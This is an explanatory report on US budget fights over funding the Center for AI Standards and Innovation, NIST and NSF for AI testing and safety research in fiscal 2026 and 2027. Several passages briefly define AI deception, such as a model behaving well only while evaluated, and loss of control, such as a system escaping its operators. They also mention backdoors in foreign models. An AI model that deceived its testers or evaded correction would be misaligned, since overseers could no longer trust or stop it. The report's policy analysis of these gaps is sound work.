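# Federal Funding for AI Safety and Evaluation: The Budget Fights of 2025–2026

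## How Congress funds AI testing, and where CAISI came from

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the United States government's main civilian office for testing advanced AI models. It began in 2023 as the U.S. AI Safety Institute and is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that maintains the country's measurement standards. In 2025 and 2026 the Trump administration named testing frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) as a priority, but also proposed deep cuts to NIST and to the National Science Foundation (NSF), which pays for much of the country's university research. For fiscal 2026 Congress reversed most of the cuts and kept CAISI's funding at about $10 million a year.

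These disputes took place in the annual appropriations process, where the same amount of money can be proposed in one document, authorized in another and required in a third. The amounts for CAISI are small enough that these differences matter.

### From the budget request to the spending plan

A fiscal year (FY) runs from 1 October to 30 September and is named for the calendar year in which it ends, so fiscal 2026 began on 1 October 2025. Work on each year's budget starts long before the year does. Szakal (2025), then acting director of NIST's program coordination office, described the sequence in *NIST Budget Update*. NIST first sends a proposal to the Commerce Department, which sends its own version to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office. OMB responds with an allocation, and the President then sends a budget request to Congress. The request sets out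 what the administration wants but has no legal force, and Congress may fund more, less or something else.

Funding for AI testing must then be included in the Commerce, Justice, Science (CJS) bill, one of the twelve regular spending bills that Congress writes each year. The House and Senate appropriations committees each draft a version, first in a subcommittee and then in the full committee. Negotiators from the two chambers agree on a single text, both chambers pass it, and the President signs it. The amount in the signed law is called the enacted level.

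The same bill funds NSF, an independent agency that supports basic research and education in engineering and the nonmedical sciences. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2026 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)* (2025), NSF is a primary source of federal support for university research in those fields. Academic computer scientists, including those who work on AI safety, seek grants from it.

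After the President signs a funding bill, NIST drafts a spending plan, Commerce and OMB review it, and Congress must approve it before the funds arrive. This can take up much of the year that the money is meant for. On 11 June 2025, with less than four months of fiscal 2025 left, Szakal still listed only an estimated date for congressional approval of that year's plan. NIST does not necessarily lose the money, because it can carry unspent research funds into the next year. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* records $81.0 million left over in its main research account at the end of fiscal 2025.

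If no funding bill has been signed by 1 October, Congress can pass a continuing resolution (CR), a stopgap that keeps agencies running, mostly at the previous year's level. Some CRs last a few weeks, but the one for fiscal 2025 covered the whole year.

An authorization law creates a program or sets a funding level for it but provides no money, whereas an appropriation lets an agency spend a stated sum. Congress often authorizes programs that it never fully funds, and it has paid for CAISI without passing a law to establish it. In January 2026, the federal technology news outlet MeriTalk reported that Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, was preparing a bill to formally establish the center. That law would make CAISI harder to abolish or redirect, but the center would still need an appropriation every year.

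### STRS and the earmark problem

Congress funds NIST through three accounts. Scientific and Technical Research and Services (STRS) pays for the laboratories and for CAISI. The second pays for manufacturing programs, and the third for buildings.

Earmarks complicate any comparison between years. An earmark is money that Congress directs to a named outside project, officially called "congressionally directed spending" in the Senate and "community project funding" in the House. Congress places many of them in NIST's accounts, and the agency passes the money to universities and other recipients rather than using it to run its own laboratories. In fiscal 2024, STRS came to $1.080 billion, of which $222.8 million was earmarks. The full-year CR for fiscal 2025 dropped the earmarks, so the account fell by 20.6 percent while the laboratories received the same $857.2 million.

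Earmarks can also make a cut look larger than it was for the laboratories. In May 2025 Public Knowledge (2025), a technology advocacy group, and its allies complained in a letter of a cut of more than 10 percent to NIST in fiscal 2024. That is right for the agency's total, which fell from $1,627.3 million to $1,460.0 million. But much of the drop was in earmarked construction projects, and by Szakal's figures the laboratory money in STRS fell by less than 4 percent, from $890.5 million to $857.2 million. The laboratory figure matters more for CAISI, and the budget tracker in *FY2027 National Institute of Standards and Technology* (2026), a page from the American Institute of Physics, leaves out earmarks unless it notes otherwise.

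### Floors, ceilings and the explanatory statement

The act usually gives STRS one large sum. Most of the instructions for dividing it appear in the explanatory statement, which Congress publishes alongside the final bill. These statements are long. The Congressional Record's *Explanatory Statement Submitted by Mrs. Murray* (2024), which covered six of the fiscal 2024 bills, takes up nearly a thousand pages.

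Such instructions often use one of two phrases. "No less than $10 million" sets a floor, so the agency must spend at least that much on the stated purpose. "Up to $10 million" sets a ceiling, so the agency may spend less, or nothing. Neither phrase adds money to the account. The money comes out of the same STRS total as the agency's work on clocks, quantum sensors and fire safety, so a large floor for AI in a shrinking account means cuts to other work.

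The statement does not by itself legally bind the agency. In *Lincoln v. Vigil* (1993), the Supreme Court held that committee reports and similar material on how an agency should use a lump sum create no legal duty to use it that way. Agencies mostly comply anyway, because the members who wrote the instructions will see the spending plan before the money is spent and will write the next year's bill. Congress can make an instruction binding by putting the sum in the act, or by having the act adopt a table from the statement, which is how it protects earmarks. A full-year CR gives the agency more discretion, because it continues a level of funding without the detailed allocations.

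### The calendar of the two cycles

Most of the dates below come from the running log that fedbudgetguy keeps in *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (C-J-S)*. The fiscal 2027 request date is the one on NSF's *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026). The status of the unfinished steps comes from *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026), the agency's budget briefing of 16 June 2026.

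| Step | Fiscal 2026 | Fiscal 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| President's request | May 2025 | 3 April 2026 |
| House subcommittee approves its bill | 15 July 2025 | 30 April 2026 |
| House committee approves its bill | 10 September 2025 | 13 May 2026 |
| Senate committee approves its bill | 17 July 2025 | Pending in mid-June 2026 |
| Fiscal year begins | 1 October 2025 | 1 October 2026 |
| Negotiators publish the final text | 5 January 2026 | Pending in mid-June 2026 |
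| House passes the final bill | 8 January 2026 | Pending in mid-June 2026 |
| Senate passes the final bill | 15 January 2026 | Pending in mid-June 2026 |
| President signs | 23 January 2026 | Pending in mid-June 2026 |
| Agency spending plan | Under executive branch review on 16 June 2026 | Follows signature |

Neither chamber held a floor vote on its own committee's CJS bill for fiscal 2026. The House committee approved its version 34 to 28, close to a party-line vote, and the negotiated text then passed the full House 397 to 28, so committee bills are best read as opening positions. President Trump signed Public Law 119-74, which combined the CJS bill with two others, on 23 January, almost four months into the fiscal year it funded. By June 2026, NIST was waiting for approval of its fiscal 2026 plan and following the fiscal 2027 bills through Congress, with work on fiscal 2028 about to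 begin.

### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

In October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on the safe, secure and trustworthy development of AI, which gave NIST a long list of tasks. The Commerce Department set up the U.S. AI Safety Institute at NIST to carry out some of them.

The AI Safety Institute's work centered on evaluation, which means testing what a model can do and how it behaves, including whether it has dangerous capabilities. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2025 Budget Submission to Congress* (2024) described the institute as a joint research body with industry, academia and civil society. The institute would write guidelines and benchmarks for evaluating and mitigating dangerous capabilities, run its own evaluations of safety and security, and sponsor competitions and joint research in red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) and in watermarking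 AI-generated content. It could not compel a company to hand over a model, so it worked by agreement. According to NIST, it signed its first two agreements in August 2024, with Anthropic and OpenAI, covering research, testing and evaluation.

Because no statute had created the institute, the next administration could change it by announcement. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it CAISI. In the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he said that censorship and regulation had operated "under the guise of national security" and promised that innovators would no longer face such limits. The center stayed inside NIST as industry's main government contact for testing commercial AI systems.

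CAISI kept much of the technical work. It would still make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that might threaten national security, with a focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Obernolte has said that the two bodies had "many of the same functions". The new description omitted watermarking and the partnership with civil society. Lutnick added assessments of foreign AI systems, including possible backdoors and covert influence, and a duty to represent American interests against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by other governments.

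The Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) described the wider change, in the same month, as an apparent shift from safety under Biden to security under Trump. By March 2026 the emphasis had moved further toward commerce, and NIST (2026) listed five focus areas for CAISI: the adoption of AI across the American economy, an international environment friendly to American AI, competition with China, secure deployment, and the protection of American AI from adversaries. NIST did not list dangerous capabilities by name, although some of the testing in Lutnick's statement could fall under secure deployment.

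### Where the $10 million came from

Accounts of CAISI usually put its budget at $10 million a year. The first $10 million originated in Congress. The Biden administration could not have included the institute in its fiscal 2024 request, which it sent in March 2023, months before the institute existed. Democratic Senators Maria Cantwell and Martin Heinrich and Republican Senators Todd Young and Mike Rounds asked the Commerce, Justice, Science (CJS) appropriators for $10 million to establish the institute, in a letter that Young's office posted.

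The appropriators agreed in part. The fiscal 2024 CJS bill, which became Division C of Public Law 118-42 in March 2024, came with "up to $10 million" for the institute, according to Senate Democrats' *Majority Leader Schumer Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Funding*. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, called the sum a down payment. Public accounts soon omitted the "up to". The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Colleagues Lead Effort to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* praised "$10 million in initial funding", and the Insights Association, a trade group for market researchers, wrote in *NIST Launches AI Safety Institute* that the law provided $10 million "specifically to stand up this new institute". NIST actually had permission to take up to $10 million from a laboratory budget that Congress had just cut. Its director, Laurie Locascio, told a House committee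 that spring that the agency had frozen hiring and pared back some programs, as Taylor (2024) reported for the American Institute of Physics.

For fiscal 2025 the Biden administration asked for far more. NIST requested an extra $47.7 million and 44 positions for AI, on a base of $35.0 million. The increase covered both the institute and NIST's other AI research, standards and testing, with no separate figure for the institute. More than half of it was for research contracts and grants. NIST projected that, with the increase, three benchmarks would be evaluated on new AI testbeds in 2025, rising to twelve in 2029, compared with none in any year without it. Axios' *House GOP budget proposals fall short for tech agencies* (2024) quoted Locascio as saying that without additional funding for the institute the work ahead would be "very, very tough". House Republicans were then seeking a 6 percent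 cut to NIST.

NIST did not get the increase, because the full-year CR (Public Law 119-4), which President Trump signed on 15 March 2025, held its laboratory programs at the fiscal 2024 level. Public Knowledge and its allies took this to mean that the institute's $10 million ceiling still applied. In a briefing that June, Szakal listed a plan to put $10.0 million of base STRS money into AI in fiscal 2025, but he did not tie it to the institute. His description of the work (AI research, testing methods, technical guidance and standards, best practices) follows the wording of the $47.7 million request almost phrase by phrase. He also listed $8.0 million for quantum science, the other field in which NIST had sought a laboratory increase that year. The $10.0 million therefore looks more like a reduced version of the broad AI increase than a budget for the institute, although part of it may well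 have gone there.

In July 2024 the Technology Modernization Fund, which is housed in the General Services Administration (GSA), also awarded the institute $10 million, according to GSA's *Technology Modernization Fund announces investments in nuclear safety and AI governance* (2024). Congress created the fund in 2017 to help civilian agencies modernize their technology and, according to MeriTalk, gave it a one-time $1 billion in the 2021 American Rescue Plan Act. The award was separate from STRS and did not recur. The fund pays in increments, so the institute did not receive the $10 million at once. NIST's accounts for fiscal 2025 show a $4.3 million transfer from GSA for "IT modernization". This is probably an installment of the award, though the entry does not mention the fund or the institute.

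The often-cited $10 million a year is thus a ceiling for fiscal 2024. A stopgap law carried that ceiling over to fiscal 2025, and a one-time award of the same size came on top of it. Neither figure is a record of what the institute spent. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, still cites $10 million for CAISI in fiscal 2026, while NIST's fiscal 2027 submission lists the center's existing base as $11 million.

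## What the administration said it wanted: the AI Action Plan and the research priorities memos

Between June 2025 and July 2026 the administration described what it wanted from federal AI testing and safety research in four documents: the Commerce Department's statement on CAISI, the AI Action Plan, and two annual memos on research priorities. All four include work that an agency would have to fund, but none gives a dollar amount.

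### CAISI's mission, June 2025

The U.S. Department of Commerce released Lutnick's statement on CAISI on 3 June 2025. The center was to lead unclassified evaluations, write security guidelines with other parts of NIST, help industry develop voluntary standards, track the adoption of foreign AI systems, and develop evaluation methods with the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments and the intelligence agencies. Lutnick gave no budget, staffing level or timetable for this work.

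His requirement that the evaluations focus on "demonstrable risks" probably gives some dangers more attention than others. A tester can show fairly directly whether a model helps with a cyberattack, but it is much harder to demonstrate in advance that a model would escape its operators' control.

In January 2026, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), described a narrower role for CAISI. He told a House hearing that it should concentrate on standards, which he called NIST's strength, MeriTalk reported. Government Executive (2026), covering the same testimony, still listed security analyses of leading frontier models among NIST's tasks under the Action Plan. The difference affects cost because testing frontier models generally takes much more specialist staff and computing power than standards work.

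### The AI Action Plan, July 2025

The White House published the AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025. OSTP led the drafting and oversees implementation, according to *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), the House Science Committee's briefing paper for a budget hearing. The plan has short statements of purpose, each followed by recommended actions for federal agencies. The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) counts 103 of these actions. Many concern deregulation, data centers, workers or exports. Four of the headings on the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* page bear directly on frontier risk.

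The AI Action Plan calls for work on interpretability, control and robustness. Interpretability research tries to explain why a model produces its outputs. Adversarial robustness is resistance to inputs designed to make a system fail. The plan doesn't define control, which usually refers to ways of keeping a system within set limits. The White House conceded that the inner workings of frontier systems are "poorly understood" and that this makes them hard to use where lives are at stake. It assigned DARPA, the Defense Department's advanced research agency, to lead a technology development program with CAISI and NSF. CSET, a technology policy center at Georgetown University, also attributed the program to the difficulty of using unpredictable systems in national security work. The White House wanted the forthcoming National AI R&D Strategic Plan to cover the same subjects, and it wanted a hackathon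 in which academics would probe AI systems for weaknesses.

Under its heading on evaluations, the plan spreads the work more widely. NIST, including CAISI, was to publish guidelines to help federal agencies run their own evaluations, and CAISI would convene agencies and researchers at least twice a year. NIST, the Energy Department and NSF would support the science of measuring AI models. Energy and NSF would also "invest" in testbeds, secure settings for trying out AI systems, which is the closest this part of the plan comes to a spending instruction.

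The White House expected that the most powerful AI systems might soon pose new risks in cyberattacks and in the development of chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. CAISI was to lead the testing of frontier models for these national security risks, working with their developers and with agencies that have expertise in those weapons. The White House had added radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons to the risks Lutnick named seven weeks earlier. CAISI would also continue to assess adversaries' systems. The White House told agencies to prioritize recruiting leading AI researchers but did not say how their salaries would be funded.

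The White House's main biosecurity measure was to require every institution that receives federal research money to order DNA and other nucleic acids from suppliers that screen orders for dangerous sequences and verify their customers. It wanted this requirement enforced rather than left to voluntary attestation, but gave no agency the lead. OSTP was to arrange for suppliers to share information about suspicious customers, and CAISI and the national security agencies would maintain the related AI evaluations.

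Much of this work falls to one small office, CAISI. The plan's full text, reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), gives CAISI a named role in 17 recommended actions, counting one that appears under two headings. These range from testing Chinese models for Communist Party talking points to setting standards for high-security data centers. The plan gives no dollar amount for the center or for any of the other work described here.

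Wilson Center researchers checked the public record on 27 August 2026 and judged seven of the 103 recommendations complete, 54 partly implemented and nine in progress. They could not verify the other 33. Model evaluation had advanced further than most areas. CAISI had published evaluations of DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 and, with the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute, a preliminary assessment of Kimi K3's cyber capabilities. All three models are Chinese, so these publications reveal little about how far CAISI had carried out the other half of its assignment, evaluating American models. Results from voluntary testing with American developers may not be public. On biosecurity, the researchers found neither the new enforcement mechanism nor the information-sharing arrangement, though a 2024 screening framework remained in force. They also found the record weaker for recommendations that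 depended on appropriations.

### The research priorities memos

Each year OSTP and OMB send federal agencies a memo on research priorities for a coming budget. Of the four documents, the fiscal 2027 memo, dated 23 September 2025, comes closest to a research agenda for AI safety. In *Fiscal Year (FY) 2027 Administration Research and Development Budget Priorities*, OMB director Russell Vought and Kratsios (2025) listed "the interpretability, controllability, and steerability of AI systems" among the areas of emphasis for fundamental research, along with adversarial robustness, resilience and security. They also listed better methods for evaluating AI, for example its reliability, accuracy and robustness.

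Vought and Kratsios also told agencies to favor biosecurity research on function-based screening and to support ways of testing whether it works. Such screening judges a biological sequence or molecule by what it would do, so it could catch a threat that resembles no known pathogen. Vought and Kratsios addressed these priorities to the heads of executive departments and agencies in general, assigned none to a particular agency, and gave no funding amounts.

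On 21 July 2026, the administration issued its fiscal 2028 memo, *Ushering in a New Golden Age of American Innovation* (Kratsios and Vought, 2026), which instead treated AI mainly as a tool for other sciences. Its central AI priority was the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched in November 2025 to use AI to double the productivity of American research within a decade. The memo asked agencies to propose scientific foundation models, datasets for training AI, and automated laboratories in which AI systems generate hypotheses, run experiments and interpret the results.

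The fiscal 2028 memo does not mention interpretability, adversarial robustness, AI evaluation or biosecurity. Its list of priorities for mathematics and computer science also leaves out machine learning, though it includes uncertainty quantification and the foundations of data science. These omissions do not cancel the earlier memo, which applied to a different budget, and safety research might still qualify as foundational work that industry is unlikely to do. But an NSF or NIST official defending an interpretability program in the fiscal 2028 budget could no longer rely on the most useful sentence in the previous memo.

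### Loss of control and deception

None of the four documents mentions "loss of control" or deception by an AI system as a risk. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop a system, and deception means that a system misleads its developers or testers, for instance by behaving well only when it is being evaluated. The Commerce statement and the Action Plan do mention hidden malicious behavior, but only the kind that an adversary might have built into a foreign AI system.

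The nearest American counterparts are the research on "AI control systems" in the Action Plan and on "controllability" in the fiscal 2027 memo. Both are broad enough to cover work on loss of control, and interpretability tools are one way to look for deception. LawAI, a legal research institute, judged that all three of the plan's actions on interpretability seemed useful for the security of frontier AI. The American Enterprise Institute's commentary *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), however, listed interpretability and model behavior among the plan's high-stakes gaps. That seems too harsh on interpretability, which has a heading and a lead agency in the plan. The criticism on model behavior holds up better. Research on how models work might eventually reveal deception, but the White House did not direct any agency to test American models for it, so the plan could be fully funded without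 paying for such a test. It did direct CAISI to test for help with weapons and cyberattacks.

### What these documents can do to a budget

The priorities memos influence decisions inside the executive branch. COSSA's *Trump Administration Releases FY 2027 R&D Priorities Memo*, from an association of social science groups, described the fiscal 2027 memo as guidance for agencies preparing their budget requests. Boston University's *Federal Government Releases Fiscal Year 2027 Research Priorities* (2025) called it a forecast of the President's next budget request. McKenzie and Zhang (2025), in *FYI science policy briefs*, noted that the memo would not directly influence federal spending. Its indirect influence can still be considerable, because the OMB director signs the memo and OMB also sets each agency's allocation. The NIST budget calendar that Szakal presented in June 2026 includes the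 memo as a step in preparing the next request.

The memos mostly reallocate money under a fixed ceiling. Kratsios and Vought told agencies to shift funds toward the physical sciences, computer science and engineering "within budget guidance levels". The 2025 memo ended with a warning that programs might need reorganization "to address changes in funding levels". An agency could follow either memo and still spend less on AI safety than before, if it cut other things more.

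The fiscal 2028 memo also applies to money that Congress has already appropriated. It gave agencies with at least $3 billion in research funding 90 days to explain how they would use their fiscal 2026 and 2027 budgets to support practices such as longer grants, prizes and faster reviews. NSF is well above that threshold, but NIST by itself is below it. These instructions cover how agencies award money and leave the choice of subjects to the ordinary budget process.

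The Action Plan came out after the fiscal 2026 request and the first committee votes on that year's bills, so the fiscal 2027 request was the first it could affect. In that request, NIST cited the plan when it asked for a larger CAISI budget. DARPA, NSF and the Energy Department could start work sooner with money they already had, if they were willing to take it from something else. Neither the plan nor the memos bind Congress.

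### The case for leaving the cost to industry

The administration has an argument for modest federal spending on AI. Kratsios and Vought wrote that industry now drives a growing part of innovation and even of basic research, where its share of national funding has doubled over half a century. They concluded that the government should not crowd into parts of AI research "where private capital is already abundant", and should support work that companies are unlikely to do. They also wanted federal money to attract private money, and for prizes they set a target of at least three private dollars for each federal one.

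Private investment in AI is large enough to make this a serious argument. At the July 2026 budget hearing, Representative Brian Babin, chair of the House Science Committee, cited Stanford's estimate that private investment in American AI companies reached nearly $286 billion in 2025, more than 23 times the Chinese figure. According to MeriTalk, Kratsios said at the same hearing that the administration planned to shift research funding from universities toward individual researchers and private companies.

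His argument is about AI research in general, and it fits some of the Action Plan's commitments better than others. Companies have reasons to pay for interpretability research, and some do. They have less reason to pay for a shared system that screens DNA orders across an industry, or for independent checks on their own models. Without such checks, the government has only the developer's word for the results, however thorough the testing. Kratsios and Vought wrote that the federal government has an advantage in funding work whose benefits are long-term, widely shared and "difficult to realize privately". Much of the safety research in the 2025 memo fits that description, which makes its absence from the 2026 memo harder to explain by their own reasoning.

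In January 2026, Kratsios said that AI was the one area where the administration had kept "a consistent amount of proposed budget funding" while trying to shrink the budget, PYMNTS reported. He was describing budget requests for AI as a whole, so his statement gives no assurance about funding for testing or safety research. Three months later, the fiscal 2027 request proposed cutting NSF's AI spending below its fiscal 2025 level.

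The table lists the commitments that bear on frontier risk, with the agency responsible for each and the funding stated in the document itself.

| Document | Commitment | Responsible agency | Funding stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce statement, June 2025 | Evaluate AI capabilities that may threaten national security, chiefly cyber, biological and chemical | CAISI | None |
| Commerce statement, June 2025 | Assess adversaries' AI systems for backdoors and covert behavior | CAISI | None |
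| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | Develop interpretability, control and robustness technology | DARPA, with CAISI and NSF | None |
| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | Hold a hackathon to test AI systems for weaknesses | Defense, Energy, Homeland Security, CAISI and NSF | None |
| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | Publish evaluation guidelines for federal agencies | NIST, including CAISI | None |
| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | Support the science of AI evaluation | NIST, Energy and NSF | None |
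| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | Build testbeds for AI systems | Energy and NSF | "Invest", with no sum |
| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | Test frontier models for cyber, chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosives risks | CAISI, with expert agencies | None |
| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | Recruit leading AI researchers into government | NIST, CAISI, Energy, Defense and intelligence agencies | None |
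| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | Require screening of nucleic acid orders by federally funded institutions | No lead agency | None |
| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | Arrange data sharing on suspicious customers | OSTP | None |
| Fiscal 2027 memo, September 2025 | Prioritize research on interpretability, controllability, robustness and AI evaluation | Research agencies generally | None |
| Fiscal 2027 memo, September 2025 | Prioritize research on function-based biosecurity screening | Research agencies generally | None |
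| Fiscal 2028 memo, July 2026 | No commitment specific to frontier risk; AI priorities center on the Genesis Mission | Research agencies generally | None |
| All four documents | Test American models for deception or loss of control: not included | None | None |

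## Fiscal 2026: the proposed NIST cut and its reversal

In May 2025 President Trump asked Congress for $831.9 million for NIST in fiscal 2026, $325.0 million (28 percent) less than the agency had in fiscal 2025. Congress enacted $1,847.1 million, more than twice the request. Most of the difference went to earmarks. NIST's laboratory programs, the part of the budget that pays for CAISI, received slightly less than in fiscal 2025.

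### The May 2025 request

The administration proposed cutting $150.0 million from STRS, the account for the laboratories and CAISI. It also proposed ending all $175.0 million of federal funding for the Hollings Manufacturing Extension Partnership (MEP), a network of centers that help small and medium-sized manufacturers. The rest of NIST's budget would not have changed.

The Department of Commerce's *Fiscal Year 2026 Congressional Budget Submission* divided the STRS cut into $125.5 million from laboratory programs, $20.7 million from standards coordination and special programs, and $3.8 million from central computing and business systems. The department expected the account to lose 579 of its 2,793 positions, about one in five, though some of the 579 were already vacant.

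The department justified each of the three reductions the same way, saying that they were consistent with government-wide reforms meant to let agencies meet their legal duties as cheaply as possible, and that they would allow NIST to invest in priority technologies "such as artificial intelligence" and quantum science. NIST would shrink or end programs including atomic spectroscopy, nanomaterials, firearm forensics, health IT standards and greenhouse gas measurement. Spending on cybersecurity and privacy would also fall, which the department attributed to the staff NIST had lost in 2025.

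By this reasoning, AI should have gained from the cuts. The department named it as one of eight priority fields and described NIST's work on tests and evaluations, technical guidelines and voluntary standards. But it requested no increase for any program and gave no figure for AI. The Biden administration had sought an extra $47.7 million for AI in its last request. Under the Trump request, any new money for AI would have had to come from other work in a smaller account, and members of Congress could not tell from the submission how much, if any, would move.

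The department's list of proposed increases, cuts and terminations has no entry for CAISI or its predecessor, the AI Safety Institute. CAISI is also absent from the department's descriptions of NIST's AI work and from both of the department's organization charts.

### Why the size of the cut varies

Official documents give at least four figures for the size of this cut. The figures differ because they use different baseline years, treat earmarks differently, and cover more or less of the agency.

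| Size of the cut | Baseline | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| $628 million (43 percent) | All of NIST, fiscal 2024 | Laboratories, MEP and $303.1 million of earmarks |
| $325.0 million (28 percent) | All of NIST, fiscal 2025 | Laboratories and MEP |
| $150.0 million (17.5 percent) | STRS without earmarks, fiscal 2024 or 2025 | Research and standards work, including CAISI |
| $125.5 million (17 percent) | Laboratory programs within STRS, fiscal 2024 | Laboratory programs only |

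The Commerce Department used the largest figure, $628 million, which measures the cut from fiscal 2024, when NIST's budget still included $303.1 million of earmarks. The full-year continuing resolution for fiscal 2025 had already dropped those earmarks, so nearly half of the $628 million was gone before the President sent his request. The $325.0 million figure excludes the earmarks and is a better measure of what the administration wanted to cut from NIST's own programs.

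Democrats on the Senate Appropriations Committee wrote in the committee's summary, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Fiscal Year 2026 Appropriations Bill*, that the final law "rejects" a $150.0 million cut to NIST's research and standards work. That figure excludes MEP, which the summary mentions separately, but it is the most relevant one for CAISI.

The House committee's comparisons imply a slightly higher request, $833.4 million, because the committee counted a $1.5 million transfer from the Justice Department. *FY26 Appropriations*, Federal Budget IQ's newsletter account of the final bill, puts the enacted STRS total $492 million above the request. By NIST's own figures, the difference is $542.0 million, so the newsletter's number is probably a mistake.

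### The Senate and House committee bills

The Senate committee approved its bill on 17 July 2025, about a week late. Three days earlier, Axios' *House GOP releases Commerce-Justice-Science bill* (2025) reported that a dispute over the FBI's headquarters had delayed the bill and damaged its chances of reaching the Senate floor.

In its report, *Departments of Commerce and Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2026* (2025), the Senate Appropriations Committee recommended $1,604.5 million for NIST, $447.6 million more than in fiscal 2025. Two thirds of the increase was for construction, and most of the construction money was earmarks. The committee kept the Manufacturing Extension Partnership (MEP) and raised Scientific and Technical Research and Services (STRS) to $1,006.6 million, including earmarks. The Senate's STRS earmarks came to about $134 million, assuming the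 final law kept every STRS project from both chambers. That would have left around $873 million for the laboratories, a small increase on the $857.2 million they had.

House Republicans released their bill on 14 July, and the full committee approved it 34 to 28 on 10 September. Friedman (2025), in *House appropriators advance fiscal 2026 Commerce Dept. budget bill*, reported that the bill included $1.28 billion for NIST, with a focus on AI and the disclosure of software vulnerabilities. That was about 11 percent more than in fiscal 2025. Axios noted in July that the bill cut science and technology funding but left out some of the deepest cuts in the President's request.

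For NIST's laboratories, however, the House bill nearly matched the President's request. The House Appropriations Committee's *House Report 119-272* recommended $980.0 million for STRS, of which $271.6 million was for outside projects. That left about $708.4 million for the laboratories, $1.3 million more than the request and $148.7 million less than in fiscal 2025. The committee saved MEP and added earmarks but accepted almost the whole laboratory cut. The majority's summary, *Fiscal Year 2026 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act* (2025), described the bill as one that "appropriately right-sizes" federal agencies.

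The House committee recommended no less than the fiscal 2025 level for AI research and measurement, along with $54 million for quantum science. Because the laboratory budget would have been 17 percent smaller, those commitments would have pushed the cuts onto other programs, much as the administration had proposed, though the administration had not guaranteed AI funding.

### How Congress described the AI work

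Both committees included money for CAISI, but they described its work differently. The negotiators then combined parts of both versions in the final explanatory statement.

| | Senate committee | House committee | Final statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funding for CAISI | $6 million | Up to $10 million | Up to $10 million |
| NIST's AI research | Equal to the fiscal 2024 level | No less than the fiscal 2025 level | No less than $55 million |
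| Purpose of the CAISI money | AI research, standards and testing | National security evaluations of leading Chinese and American models | AI research, standards and testing |
| Dangerous capabilities | Give priority to those that could cause large-scale catastrophic harm | Develop voluntary tests for alignment, safety and risk mitigation | Carried over from the committee reports |
| Testing before release | Build the capacity and work toward it with companies in fiscal 2026 | Highlight its importance | Carried over from the committee reports |
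| Foreign models | Publish regular unclassified assessments | Compare with American models and estimate the gap | Carried over from the committee reports |

The Senate committee was more explicit about severe risks. It directed NIST to prioritize testing AI capabilities that might cause "large-scale catastrophic harm", and named cybersecurity, biosecurity and nuclear security as areas of concern. It also encouraged NIST to build infrastructure for testing the most capable models before release. On the screening of synthetic genes, which the AI Action Plan also covered, the committee told NIST to concentrate on pathogens that could cause a pandemic. NIST already had a two-year research agreement with the Engineering Biology Research Consortium, a nonprofit, to develop tools against the misuse of AI in this field.

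The House committee was more concerned with competition from China. It wanted CAISI to measure the capabilities of Chinese frontier models, compare them with American ones, look for vulnerabilities, estimate the gap between the two countries, and project what China might build next. CAISI would also investigate Chinese attempts to exploit American models. Within 90 days of the law's enactment, NIST was to report on the money, staff and operational capability this work required. The report would go to three recipients, including the House select committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party. The House committee set its $10 million limit before it had an estimate of what the evaluations would cost.

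The House committee also asked NIST to continue developing voluntary standards and tests for "AI alignment, safety, and risk mitigation". Alignment usually means making an AI system behave as its developers and users intend, so research on deceptive or uncontrollable systems could fit under it. The Trump administration did not use the word "alignment" in its account of CAISI's mission. Neither committee mentioned loss of control or deception by an AI system in its instructions on NIST's AI work.

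### The final law and who supported it

After a record-long government shutdown, the negotiators worked through December and published their text on 5 January 2026. The administration announced its support two days later, although the bill provided more than twice what the President had requested for NIST. The House passed it 397 to 28 and the Senate 82 to 15, and President Trump signed it as Public Law 119-74 on 23 January.

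Under the explanatory statement, as quoted by Federal Budget IQ, NIST was to spend "no less than $55,000,000" on its AI research and measurement science and "up to $10,000,000" on expanding its AI work through CAISI. The negotiators took the amount and the ceiling from the House report but dropped its reference to Chinese and American models. The stated purpose, to advance AI research, standards and testing, repeats the Senate committee's wording.

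The dropped wording may still guide the agency. According to Congress' *Commerce, Justice, Science; Energy and Water Development; and Interior and Environment Appropriations*, the joint statement refers to the language of both committee reports "unless otherwise noted". CAISI therefore probably inherited both the Senate's priority on catastrophic harm and the House's comparisons with China, with up to $10 million to cover both.

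NIST counted $35.0 million as its AI base when it prepared its fiscal 2025 request. The $55 million floor in the final statement looks like a sizable increase, although the two figures may not cover the same work. The House and Senate committees had tied AI research to earlier funding levels without giving a dollar amount, so the floor gave Congress a clearer number to check against NIST's spending plan.

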